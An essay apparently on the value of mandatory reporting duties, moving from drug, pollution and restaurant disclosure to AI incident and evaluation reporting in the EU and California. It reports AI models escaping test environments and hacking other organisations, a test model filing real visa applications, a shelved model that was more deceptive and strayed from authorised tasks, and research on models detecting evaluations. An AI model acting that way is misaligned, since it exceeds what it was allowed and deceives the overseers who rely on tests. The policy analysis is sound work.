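The 15 reports could not prove that the vaccine was responsible, but the CDC learned from them what to study and had the staff to do so within months. The outcome is harder to judge. The virus was then killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries where the vaccine might have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Replacement vaccines took until about 2006 to reach most markets. The warning was correct, but its value also depends on whether withdrawing the vaccine everywhere was the right response.

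Many other withdrawals began with reports. *Post-Marketing Withdrawal of 462 Medicinal Products Because of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covered withdrawals worldwide from 1953 to 2013. The supporting evidence was anecdotal reports in 72% of cases. This doesn't establish that the withdrawals were justified, and a list of withdrawn drugs can't show how many other reports were false alarms. The process was also slow, with a median of six years from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal, and that interval did not consistently shorten over the decades.

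Most drug side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. For specific serious reactions the median was still 85%, so 15 reports would represent about 100 cases.

Missing reports do less damage when the side effect is rare and distinctive, like a bowel obstruction in an infant. A few extra heart attacks among older patients are much harder to notice. The manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004, after five years on sale, because a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. For common harms, a regulator may learn more from a well-designed study than from any number of reports.

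### Toxic emissions

Congress created the US Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Industrial plants have to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that such disclosure rules are meant to reduce pollution through pressure from the public and others with a stake in the company, while keeping enforcement costs low.

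Reported releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993, and by another 10% over the next five years. Publicity probably contributed to the decline. When the first figures came out, the share prices of some heavy polluters fell, and the firms with the largest falls later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel used the EPA's later expansion of the chemical list to study how thousands of plants responded to a new reporting duty. They found that plants close to their company's headquarters improved especially quickly.

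But the inventory cannot be credited with the whole decline. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that only plants covered by the duty report their releases, so there is no record of what similar plants did without it. Evidence suggests that oil refineries' toxic releases fell largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other pollutants. After the EPA extended the duty to plants handling smaller amounts of lead and mercury, preliminary research found no significant effect on mercury releases and often an increase in lead releases.

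Pollution may have fallen less than the reports suggest. A plant that drops below the reporting threshold disappears from the totals even if it still pollutes, and in Massachusetts this could account for as much as 40% of the reported decline. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show similar reductions. Monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a plant misreported.

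They therefore checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real measurements, numbers starting with 1 are much more common than numbers starting with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow the expected pattern, which suggests plants were not measuring accurately.

The Center for Public Integrity's *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory doesn't offer full picture of pollution* notes that the EPA warns users that the quantities in the inventory are often estimates. Canada has a similar register, and Walker (2018), in *Effectiveness of the national pollutant release inventory as a policy tool*, found that steel, power and oil facilities there reported rising emissions.

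Errors can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica reports that its journalists found entries on the EPA's website that seemed to show dangerous emissions. The entries were public, yet they had led to no outcry or enforcement. When the journalists investigated, they found that the entries were false. If a regulator or local group had been relying on them, someone would probably have caught the mistakes earlier.

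### Restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades should be an easy case for consumer disclosure, because a customer only has to read one letter in a window. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, which recommends grading to other cities, associates the programme with a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) had estimated a 20% fall.

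Those estimates look much weaker now. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. The same apparent benefit appeared in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

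New York began posting restaurant inspection grades in 2010. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, analyzed more than 700,000 inspections across ten jurisdictions. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and grading had not discernibly reduced food poisoning. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A, so the grades did little to help customers choose.

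New York's system also used up the regulator's time. A restaurant that missed an A got another inspection before it had to post a grade, and could then contest the result. Stanford RegLab reports that inspectors spent less time on the worst offenders and more on grade disputes, while appeals flooded the administrative courts. The Standard Cost Model would not have counted this burden on inspectors and courts.

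Some evidence on New York is more positive. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* finds that the grading policy led restaurants to comply better with food safety rules, though it did not significantly raise sales or the city's revenue. The positive and negative findings could both be right if restaurants fixed the faults that inspectors penalized and those faults seldom made anyone ill.

### The case against mandated disclosure

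Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that laws requiring disclosure to ordinary people usually fail, in areas from mortgages to medical consent. For such a law to work, legislators have to choose the right information, firms have to present it clearly, and people have to read it, understand it and use it well. Most people skip it, often sensibly, because the subject is complicated and they have better uses for their time. Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. Legislators keep requiring more disclosure because it looks inexpensive and almost nobody opposes it.

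Data on what people read supports critics of consumer disclosure. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of about 48,000 visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read much.

Disclosure duties may lead firms to change their products even if few customers read the label, because firms may prefer changing a product to publishing an embarrassing number. A 2019 review by Shangguan and colleagues of 60 food labelling studies found that labelling was associated with a 64% reduction in manufacturers' use of artificial trans fats, though only a few studies measured this. Consumers' calorie intake fell by about 7%.

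Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is about people who face an unfamiliar decision once and have no training for it, whereas an aviation analyst reads reports all day and knows what to look for. The argument therefore gives officials good reason to doubt notices to consumers, but much weaker reason to doubt reports to a specialist authority.

### When authorities receive too much

Reports can also overwhelm the specialists who receive them. American banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 large banks that together had filed more than 640,000 such reports in a year. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The rate of use is probably higher, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank.

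Banks have good reason to file too many reports, because they can face heavy penalties for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting a harmless one. The unnecessary reports make the useful ones harder to find, so a stricter duty can leave investigators knowing less.

Health care has a similar problem with quality measures. According to RegLab, American practices spend 785 hours per physician each year reporting them, at a total cost of more than $15.4 billion. In the survey behind that figure, only 27% of practices thought the measures represented the quality of care at least moderately well. This is the best kind of evidence for cutting a reporting duty, because the cost is large and the people who know the work best doubt that the measures reflect it.

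### Conditions for success

The reporting systems that worked best had a reader with the time to study the reports and the powers to act on them, a common format, protection for those who report, and a pending decision that needed the data. This list comes from a small number of well-known cases, and nobody has tested it by removing one condition at a time, though a few comparisons show what individual conditions contribute.

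Some American states only passed on the Toxics Release Inventory's raw figures for local plants, while others analysed them. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that spreading raw data lowered the number of pounds released but hardly changed the risk to health, which fell significantly in states that processed the data. Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so a plant can cut its total without making anyone safer, and somebody has to work out which releases matter. Analysis is still not enough without the power to act on it. NASA's analysts, for example, can't change a flight path themselves and have to persuade the FAA to do it.

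A common reporting format matters most for rare events. One country might dismiss two cases of an unusual side effect as chance, but two cases in each of 20 countries form a pattern. Drug regulators agreed on a standard electronic report, and the World Health Organization's database now combines tens of millions of reports from around the world. A common format doesn't make poor information reliable, as the emissions data shows.

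The clearest evidence on protecting people who report comes from Denmark. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and others in aviation, but also made the reports confidential and shielded people from punishment for most honest mistakes. The Danish air traffic service received about 980 reports from controllers in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The duty and the protection changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The increase in reports also doesn't show that accidents fell. But the authority had plainly learned very little about what was happening in its airspace from the 15 reports of the year before.

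The last condition is that the report can change a decision. The CDC could suspend a vaccine within weeks of spotting a pattern, whereas the Toxics Release Inventory isn't tied to any particular decision. Legislators can partly build this condition into the law. A 2014 EU aviation regulation gives people and organisations 72 hours to report an occurrence. If an organisation finds a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, the final results within three months. The authority must then monitor the organisation's response and can require further action if that response is inadequate.

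## Which decisions AI incident and evaluation reports could change

An authority can use an AI register to decide where to inspect. Incident reports can lead it to order a fix or warn other developers, and evaluation reports can help determine whether a company should release a model and with what safeguards. During 2026, AI models broke out of their test environments at several companies, which provided some evidence of how officials and developers respond to such information. Much of that information reached them even though no law required anyone to report it.

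### Registers and inspections

Once the EU database fills up, a regulator will be able to use it to choose which exempted hiring systems to inspect. Suppose the regulator can inspect 20 providers a year, and 10% of those claiming the exemption do so wrongly. If it picked providers at random, it would expect to catch two. If the database entries let it narrow the search to a group in which 30% are wrong, it would expect to catch six. The database's value would be the benefit of catching four more misclassified systems a year, plus the time officials save by not compiling the list themselves.

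The database will be less useful to a regulator looking for products affected by a fault in a general-purpose model, because none of the seven items left in an exempted system's entry identifies the model it runs on.

Organisations also disagree about what belongs in a register. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, reports that after a 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, at best half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so. Customs and Border Protection refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. New York City officials working on a similar project worried that the rules would cover "every calculator and Excel document". The AI Act lists the covered uses in more detail, but providers still judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption.

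### One fault at several companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly. Days later, Anthropic said its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

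One company's disclosure apparently led others to check their own records for the same fault. A confidential report to a regulator would have had that effect only if the regulator had warned the other companies.

The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's notification insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. By October the office was also investigating Anthropic, though Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

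In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force responded by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

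The information clearly changed decisions, but reporting duties contributed little to those changes. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that AI agents had breached. California's reporting duty had no value for this incident, because officials would have learned just as much without it.

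After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. If OpenAI had been required to notify a named recipient, with a 72-hour deadline like New York's, the government would have known nearly four weeks sooner. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

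### What the reporting thresholds leave out

Outsiders can't yet count the reports that developers have filed under these laws, because California's first summary is due in 2027. The best public evidence on the reports' quality is the AI Office's low opinion of OpenAI's notification.

The number of reportable incidents may be small. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the definition in California's law, which New York and Illinois largely share. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable in the EU but warns that future incidents may not be.

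Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, offer a way to see what a reporting system will miss. They break its design into seven choices and use them to compare reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Here are the seven choices, with the way California made each one:

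| Design choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from incidents, or holding firms accountable | Mainly helping the government monitor and respond |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside experts, governments | Developers and the public report to the emergency services office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
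| How far the danger got | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | Mostly harm, with at least one kind of near miss |
| Compulsion | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Anonymised public summaries from 2027 |

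The fourth choice matters most for the 2026 incidents, because most of them injured nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a law that covers only serious harm will miss most of the events developers could learn from. But a very low threshold would make the useful reports hard to find among product complaints.

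Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people report less when they expect punishment. A lawsuit in California may soon test this. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The lawsuit may be justified, but other developers will notice that OpenAI had disclosed the incident itself.

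Voluntary reporting would not easily replace a reporting duty, because companies may not take part. American railways have a confidential system for reporting near misses, modelled on NASA's for aviation, but only 23 of 800 companies joined it. AI developers compete fiercely and might be just as reluctant to join.

Mandatory reporting has reduced harm in at least one neighbouring field. Wei and Heim cite research finding that US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. These percentages may not carry over to AI, because a near miss is harder to define than a breach of personal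 data, but the loophole shows that small changes in the definition of a reportable incident can affect how well a reporting duty works.

GovAI recommends that governments widen their definitions of an incident to include near misses and events during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules specifying the data that developers must preserve, and trials of legal protection for early, candid reports. The investigations would probably cost the most, but they could also be the most useful, since the limited, voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete safety lessons but left important questions open.

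Even with a better definition, reporting rules would miss some dangers if they covered only frontier developers. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never hear about an attack that uses it. Matias and Zhang therefore argue for independent reporting channels that cover open models and AI agents, where victims and outside researchers could report attacks the developer doesn't know about.

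### Evaluation reports and the decision to release

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The company had planned to release it in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

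In this case, a test result clearly changed a release decision, but no regulator was involved. OpenAI ran the tests, held the results and set the standard. A duty to report such results adds value only where an authority would act differently from the developer, for instance if a company under commercial pressure wanted to release a model that had performed just as badly in tests.

The current duties might never have brought these results to an authority. The EU code requires a model report when a model reaches the market, and California requires a transparency report when a model is released. A developer that shelves a model may not have to produce either, though California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use might include some of the same information. Officials will therefore mostly see tests that models passed, even though they could learn more about warning signs from the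 failures.

Once a model is on the market, the AI Office has to decide which of its powers to use. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to the model to test it, require safeguards and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". It could use a model report to decide which developer to talk to first, and whether to focus its limited testing capacity on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

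*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an evaluation report of new cyber or biological capabilities could also lead national security experts to propose further tests. Other developers could use the report to revise their safety thresholds. Legislators could use a series of reports to check the computing thresholds that their laws use as a proxy for a model's capability. If models below a threshold began to show the same dangerous abilities as models above it, legislators would have a reason to lower it.

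The same report is worth more to an authority with stronger powers. SB 53 does not let California stop a release, so a worrying report can mainly influence customers, legislators and the attorney general. In November, the state published recommendations for independent safety testing, wider incident reporting and an emergency power to shut down dangerous models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If these recommendations become law, an evaluation report could help the state decide whether to order a shutdown.

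### How complete the reports are

California's legislators concluded in 2025 that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, in findings that Cal OES reproduces. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard led by Stanford researchers, is consistent with that conclusion. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects new questions and newly added companies, and the index covers subjects such as training data as well as safety tests, so it is only a rough measure of how complete evaluation reports are.

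A complete report can also be wrong. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The EU AI Office is better placed to check what providers report. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand documents and fine a provider whose answers are incomplete or misleading.

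### Who reads them

The Next Web put the AI Office's enforcement unit at 36 people in July 2026, and Fortune reported that the office was hiring another 38 to monitor AI companies. That is still a small team to oversee every large developer selling in the EU. But according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

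In the invented example, reading 600 incident reports at ten hours each would take 6,000 hours, the work of about four full-time officials, which a team of this size could manage. Investigating even a few incidents could take far longer, because officials have to reconstruct what a model did and test the developer's explanation.

Kolt and colleagues say a government body that receives reports needs secure storage, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act. Few existing bodies have all four. An emergency services office knows how to respond to a disaster but has little experience judging AI evaluations, while a technical institute may understand the tests but have no power to order anything. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different types of information to different bodies, such as biological risks to a biosecurity agency. Reports would then reach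 people better able to assess them, but officials would need to watch for patterns spread across several agencies.

Governments also compete with AI companies for people who can do this work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, notes that one of its writers has joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

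### The case for rules that produce evidence

*Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. This applies the earlier quasi-option argument that waiting is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime.

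*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that want evidence-based policy should first make rules that help people identify, study and debate the risks. It accepts that evidence is irreplaceable, but warns that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. The paper sets out 15 goals for such rules and finds substantial room for progress in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US.

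*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani and colleagues, similarly counts simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside observed harm. A government that accepted only observed harm as evidence could not use an evaluation report that revealed a danger in advance. Kolt and colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers need visibility into frontier AI before they can choose sensible aims, let alone rules.

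People with different views on regulation like this approach. Brookings describes disclosure as building the "information infrastructure" for future AI policy. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praises the same law for avoiding rigid technical requirements and leaving companies free to experiment. They may disagree once the reports arrive and somebody proposes to act on them.

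The events of 2026 support the main premise, since new evidence changed policy in California within months. They offer less support for SB 53's design, because its threshold excluded the incident that mattered most. Legislators could also collect reports year after year instead of making decisions, a risk that Casper and colleagues would recognise. Legislators could reduce this risk by stating in advance which findings would lead to stricter rules and which would allow looser ones.

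### Rules that don't match the harm

Guha and colleagues think that many proposals for AI disclosure and registration would do little to reduce the harms that motivate them. They would ask whether complying with a proposal is likely to reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and whether firms can comply at all. Their main example is the fear that language models will help people make biological weapons. Registering models does nothing about laboratories or suppliers of raw materials, where controls might work better. They wrote about much weaker models than today's, so their doubts about the size of the danger are out of date, but their two questions are still good.

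They also point out that disclosure may work in financial markets largely because shareholders can sue over false statements, analysts work out what dense filings imply for prices, and investors can easily sell. Few people do anything equivalent for an AI safety framework, so the objection is strong against California's public disclosures. Like the case against consumer notices, it is weaker against reports to a specialist authority such as the AI Office.

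Guha and colleagues recommend that governments concentrate on closing information gaps about emerging AI risks, and give adverse event reporting as an example. They therefore largely agree with Casper and colleagues about incident reports. The two groups disagree more about registers, because Guha and colleagues doubt that registration criteria would track risk.

### Tests that mislead

An evaluation is less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, because the model could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that the best model in the study, given one test conversation and one real one, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 92%.

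Test results can falsely reassure officials when models detect that they are being tested. Suppose 20% of new models have some dangerous tendency, and a test catches 80% of those while wrongly failing 5% of safe models. After a pass, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 20% to 5%. But if half of the dangerous models that would have failed detect the test and pass it, the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, and the chance after a pass is nearly 14%. An official who still assumes 5% will underestimate the risk by almost two thirds.

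An official who knows how weak the test is can still learn something from it, because 14% is lower than 20%. The problem is therefore most serious when a report gives results without saying how reliable the tests are. Requiring developers to state how often their tests miss known problems would help, and so would letting the authority run its own tests. Failures are also harder to dismiss than passes, since the developer of GPT-6.1 Astra had a motive to release it and no obvious reason to invent poor results.

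### Secrets and technical detail

California reduced the risk that reports expose trade secrets by exempting incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from its public records law, so competitors can't get them through a records request. Kolt and colleagues propose giving commercially sensitive details about development only to governments, while sharing safety information with independent experts and with developers that contribute their own reports.

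Neither measure stops a hacker, and a government archive of AI weaknesses would be an attractive target. Authorities could limit the damage from a breach by not collecting details they have no plan to use, such as step-by-step instructions for bypassing a safeguard.

Companies may also gain influence by reporting too much. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses "information capture", in which regulated firms use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. If a model report runs to hundreds of pages, officials may have to ask the developer what it means. A standard summary and outside experts would make officials less dependent on the developer, but the experts would need funding.

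Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they expect their reports to be used in court. This is a good argument for GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

Some evaluation reports lose much of their value within months. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By then, test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra would have been of little use in judging what OpenAI's newest model could do.

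Descriptions of faults can stay useful for longer. Anthropic's test model submitted real visa applications in May and again in August. If someone had noticed and reported the fault in May, the report would still have been useful in August.

When AI progresses faster, each report loses its value sooner, which can make frequent reporting more worthwhile. Suppose a report loses half its usefulness every six months. If an authority gets one report a year, its information is on average 54% as useful as a fresh report. With quarterly reports, the average is about 85%. If reports took two years to lose half their usefulness, switching from yearly to quarterly reports would raise the average only from 85% to 96%. Annual reporting may therefore be enough for a product that changes slowly, while a frontier model may need quarterly updates or a new report whenever its capabilities change significantly.

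Officials also have to make decisions without a report, and then they rely on even older knowledge. Kolt and colleagues give the example of the AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models.

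## Ways to count information value in an impact assessment

An assessor can say something useful about the benefit of a reporting duty without a large research budget. The easiest method is to write down who will read the reports and what they might do differently. Break-even analysis takes a little more work. A full value-of-information estimate or a trial period takes much more, so governments should keep those for duties that cost a lot or whose benefits nobody can judge in advance.

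### Naming the decision

To find out how the reports will be used, the assessor only has to ask the authority that will receive them. The answer can be short, for example that two officials will read each AI incident report and decide within a week whether to order a recall. The assessor can ask the same about each item on the form. If nobody at the authority can name a use for an item, that is a good reason to drop it.

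US federal agencies already have to do something like this. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must approve any federal form or reporting duty that applies to ten or more people or firms. OMB weighs the burden against the information's "practical utility", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995) defines as "actual, not merely the theoretical or potential, usefulness". The agency must also show that it can't get the same information elsewhere and that it has chosen the least burdensome way to collect it.

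The test has some legal force, because an agency generally can't penalise a firm for ignoring a form that lacks a valid OMB approval number. OMB also won't normally approve a requirement to report more often than quarterly unless the agency shows a legal or other substantial need. The 2024 proposal for frontier AI developers set a quarterly schedule, the most frequent one allowed without showing that need.

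But OMB hardly ever refuses a request. *Restoring the Lost Promise of a Paperwork Budget*, an essay from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that wants a binding cap on paperwork, reports that OMB turned down more than 4% of requests in President Reagan's first term and 0.27% in George W. Bush's. In President Trump's first term, it turned down 0.04% of more than 10,000 requests. One of the three outright refusals was for the Naval Academy's application form, which OMB wanted resubmitted with the correct ethnic categories.

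These figures cover refusals for any reason, so they don't show how often a form was refused because it wasn't useful. They also miss weak proposals that agencies changed along the way or never submitted. Counting withdrawn requests would add about two percentage points. Still, the Cicero Institute estimates that at most the equivalent of five full-time staff review these requests for the whole government. GAO's *Regulatory Management* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 3,000 to 5,000 actions on such requests a year in the late 1990s. At that rate, five people would each have to handle two to four every working day.

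OMB also treats a collection as necessary if Congress specifically ordered it, and examines only the parts that the agency chose. If Congress passed a law requiring AI incident reports, OMB could question the items on the form but not the decision to have one.

An agency can abuse the test by writing that the information "will support oversight", which is true of almost any form. The rules make this easy because they require a "specific, objectively supported estimate of burden" but only a brief description, in the public notice, of why the agency wants the information and how it will use it. OMB (2023) acknowledges that information collections have value, but nobody has to estimate it. A stricter test would make the agency name the official who will decide, the options open to that official, and a finding that would lead to each option.

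### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, the assessor works out how large or how likely an unmeasured benefit must be for a rule to cover its cost. Circular A-4 recommends this when a rule has important benefits that nobody can express in money. For a reporting duty, the simplest version is:

**q = C ÷ V**

- q is how often the authority must act on the reports for the duty to pay for itself.
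- C is the yearly cost of the duty.
- V is what the reports are worth in a year when the authority acts on them.

In the invented example, the reports were worth €4.45 million a year to a regulator that always acted on them. Filing them costs €600,000, so they pay for themselves if the regulator acts on them at least 13.5% of the time. Other reasonable assumptions give much higher thresholds:

| Costs counted | Chance of a defect | Value if acted on | How often the regulator must act |
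|---|---|---|---|
| Filing only | 5% | €4.45 million | 13.5% |
| Filing and reading | 5% | €4.45 million | 19% |
| Filing and reading, with staff time at providers worth three times its pay | 5% | €4.45 million | 46% |
| Filing and reading | 2% | €1.18 million | 71% |
| Filing and reading | 1% | €0.09 million | The duty can't break even |

If an assessor published only the first row, the duty would look almost certain to be worthwhile. The whole table shows that the case for the duty depends on how common defects are, so its supporters should look for evidence on that first.

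Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, gives the best-known defence of the method. From 2009 to 2012, he ran the White House office that reviews federal rules. When a central estimate of the benefit is impossible, he recommends looking for a lower or upper bound. Failing that, officials can compare the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as a statistical life, which was valued at about $9 million at the time. If neither works, they can at least state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost.

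One of his examples is a fuel-economy label that would cost the car industry $15 million. The agency can't estimate how much better-informed buyers will save, but it expects sales of more than 12 million cars a year. The label therefore breaks even if it saves buyers an average of $1.25 per car, which seems easy to achieve.

Sunstein also warns that dividing a cost into tiny units can mislead. The Justice Department once defended part of a rule on accessible toilets by calculating that wheelchair users would need to value it at only about $2.20 per visit to justify its cost. For someone who uses an office toilet 600 times a year, $2 a visit comes to $1,200. An assessor should give the total alongside the unit figure.

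The method is weakest for rare disasters. The Department of Homeland Security has used it to compare the cost of security rules with the damage from a terrorist attack. In Sunstein's example, new airport scanners cost $900 million and a single attack could cost far more. If nobody knows how much the scanners reduce the chance of an attack, the comparison would support almost any spending on security. He concedes that an agency that goes ahead on this basis is "relying on a hunch, or stating the conclusion".

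Sunstein replies that some decisions are hard because a crucial fact is missing, and break-even analysis at least identifies that fact. It also puts the agency's assumption on record, so that critics can challenge it now and officials can check it later. This is a good reason to publish the threshold, but it doesn't show that the rule will meet it. The Justice Department calculated that a rule against rape in prisons would break even if it prevented 1,671 rapes a year. Sunstein thinks the department should also have explained why it expected the rule to prevent that many.

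Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, a reply to Sunstein, welcomes the method as long as it doesn't divert effort from measuring benefits properly.

### A calculation the US government left unfinished

The US cybersecurity agency CISA considered a break-even analysis for a reporting duty but did not complete it. A 2022 law requires organisations in critical sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA (2024) estimated that its proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations and cost $244.6 million a year, of which government would bear about 44%. It described the benefits in words, listed several estimates of what a cyber incident costs, and asked the public how many incidents the rule might affect and how much early warning would help.

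Dividing the rule's yearly cost by each loss estimate gives the number of incidents it would have to prevent:

| Loss estimate | Loss per incident | Incidents to prevent each year |
|---|---|---|
| Typical incident (geometric mean) | $266,000 | About 920 |
| Average incident | $25 million | About 10 |
| Incident at the 95th percentile | $52 million | About 5 |
| Median business interruption, from a separate study | $82 million | About 3 |

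CISA considered using the $52 million figure because the rule covers only substantial incidents. CISA's data includes about ten incidents a year that cost at least that much, so the rule would have to prevent about half of them, which seems like a lot for a reporting requirement to achieve.

The rule can look much better when judged against all the losses in the same data. Very large incidents often cost far more than $52 million, and the worst cost $12 billion. Recorded losses total about $4.7 billion a year, so the rule would break even if it reduced them by about 5%. This test is fairer because it uses actual losses instead of a minimum. It may still be too strict, since the data includes only incidents with a reported loss.

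Break-even analysis can also test a single provision. CISA rejected a proposal to cut the time organisations must keep incident records from two years to six months. The change would have saved $18 million a year, but the agency argued that it would hamper investigations. If an incident costs $52 million, the two-year period pays for itself by helping to prevent one about every three years. Investigators could say whether older records are useful that often.

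### Whether the EU register breaks even

The Commission expected registration of exempted systems under the AI Act to cost €148,500 a year. The question is whether checking providers' own classifications is worth that amount plus the cost of running the part of the database that covers these systems.

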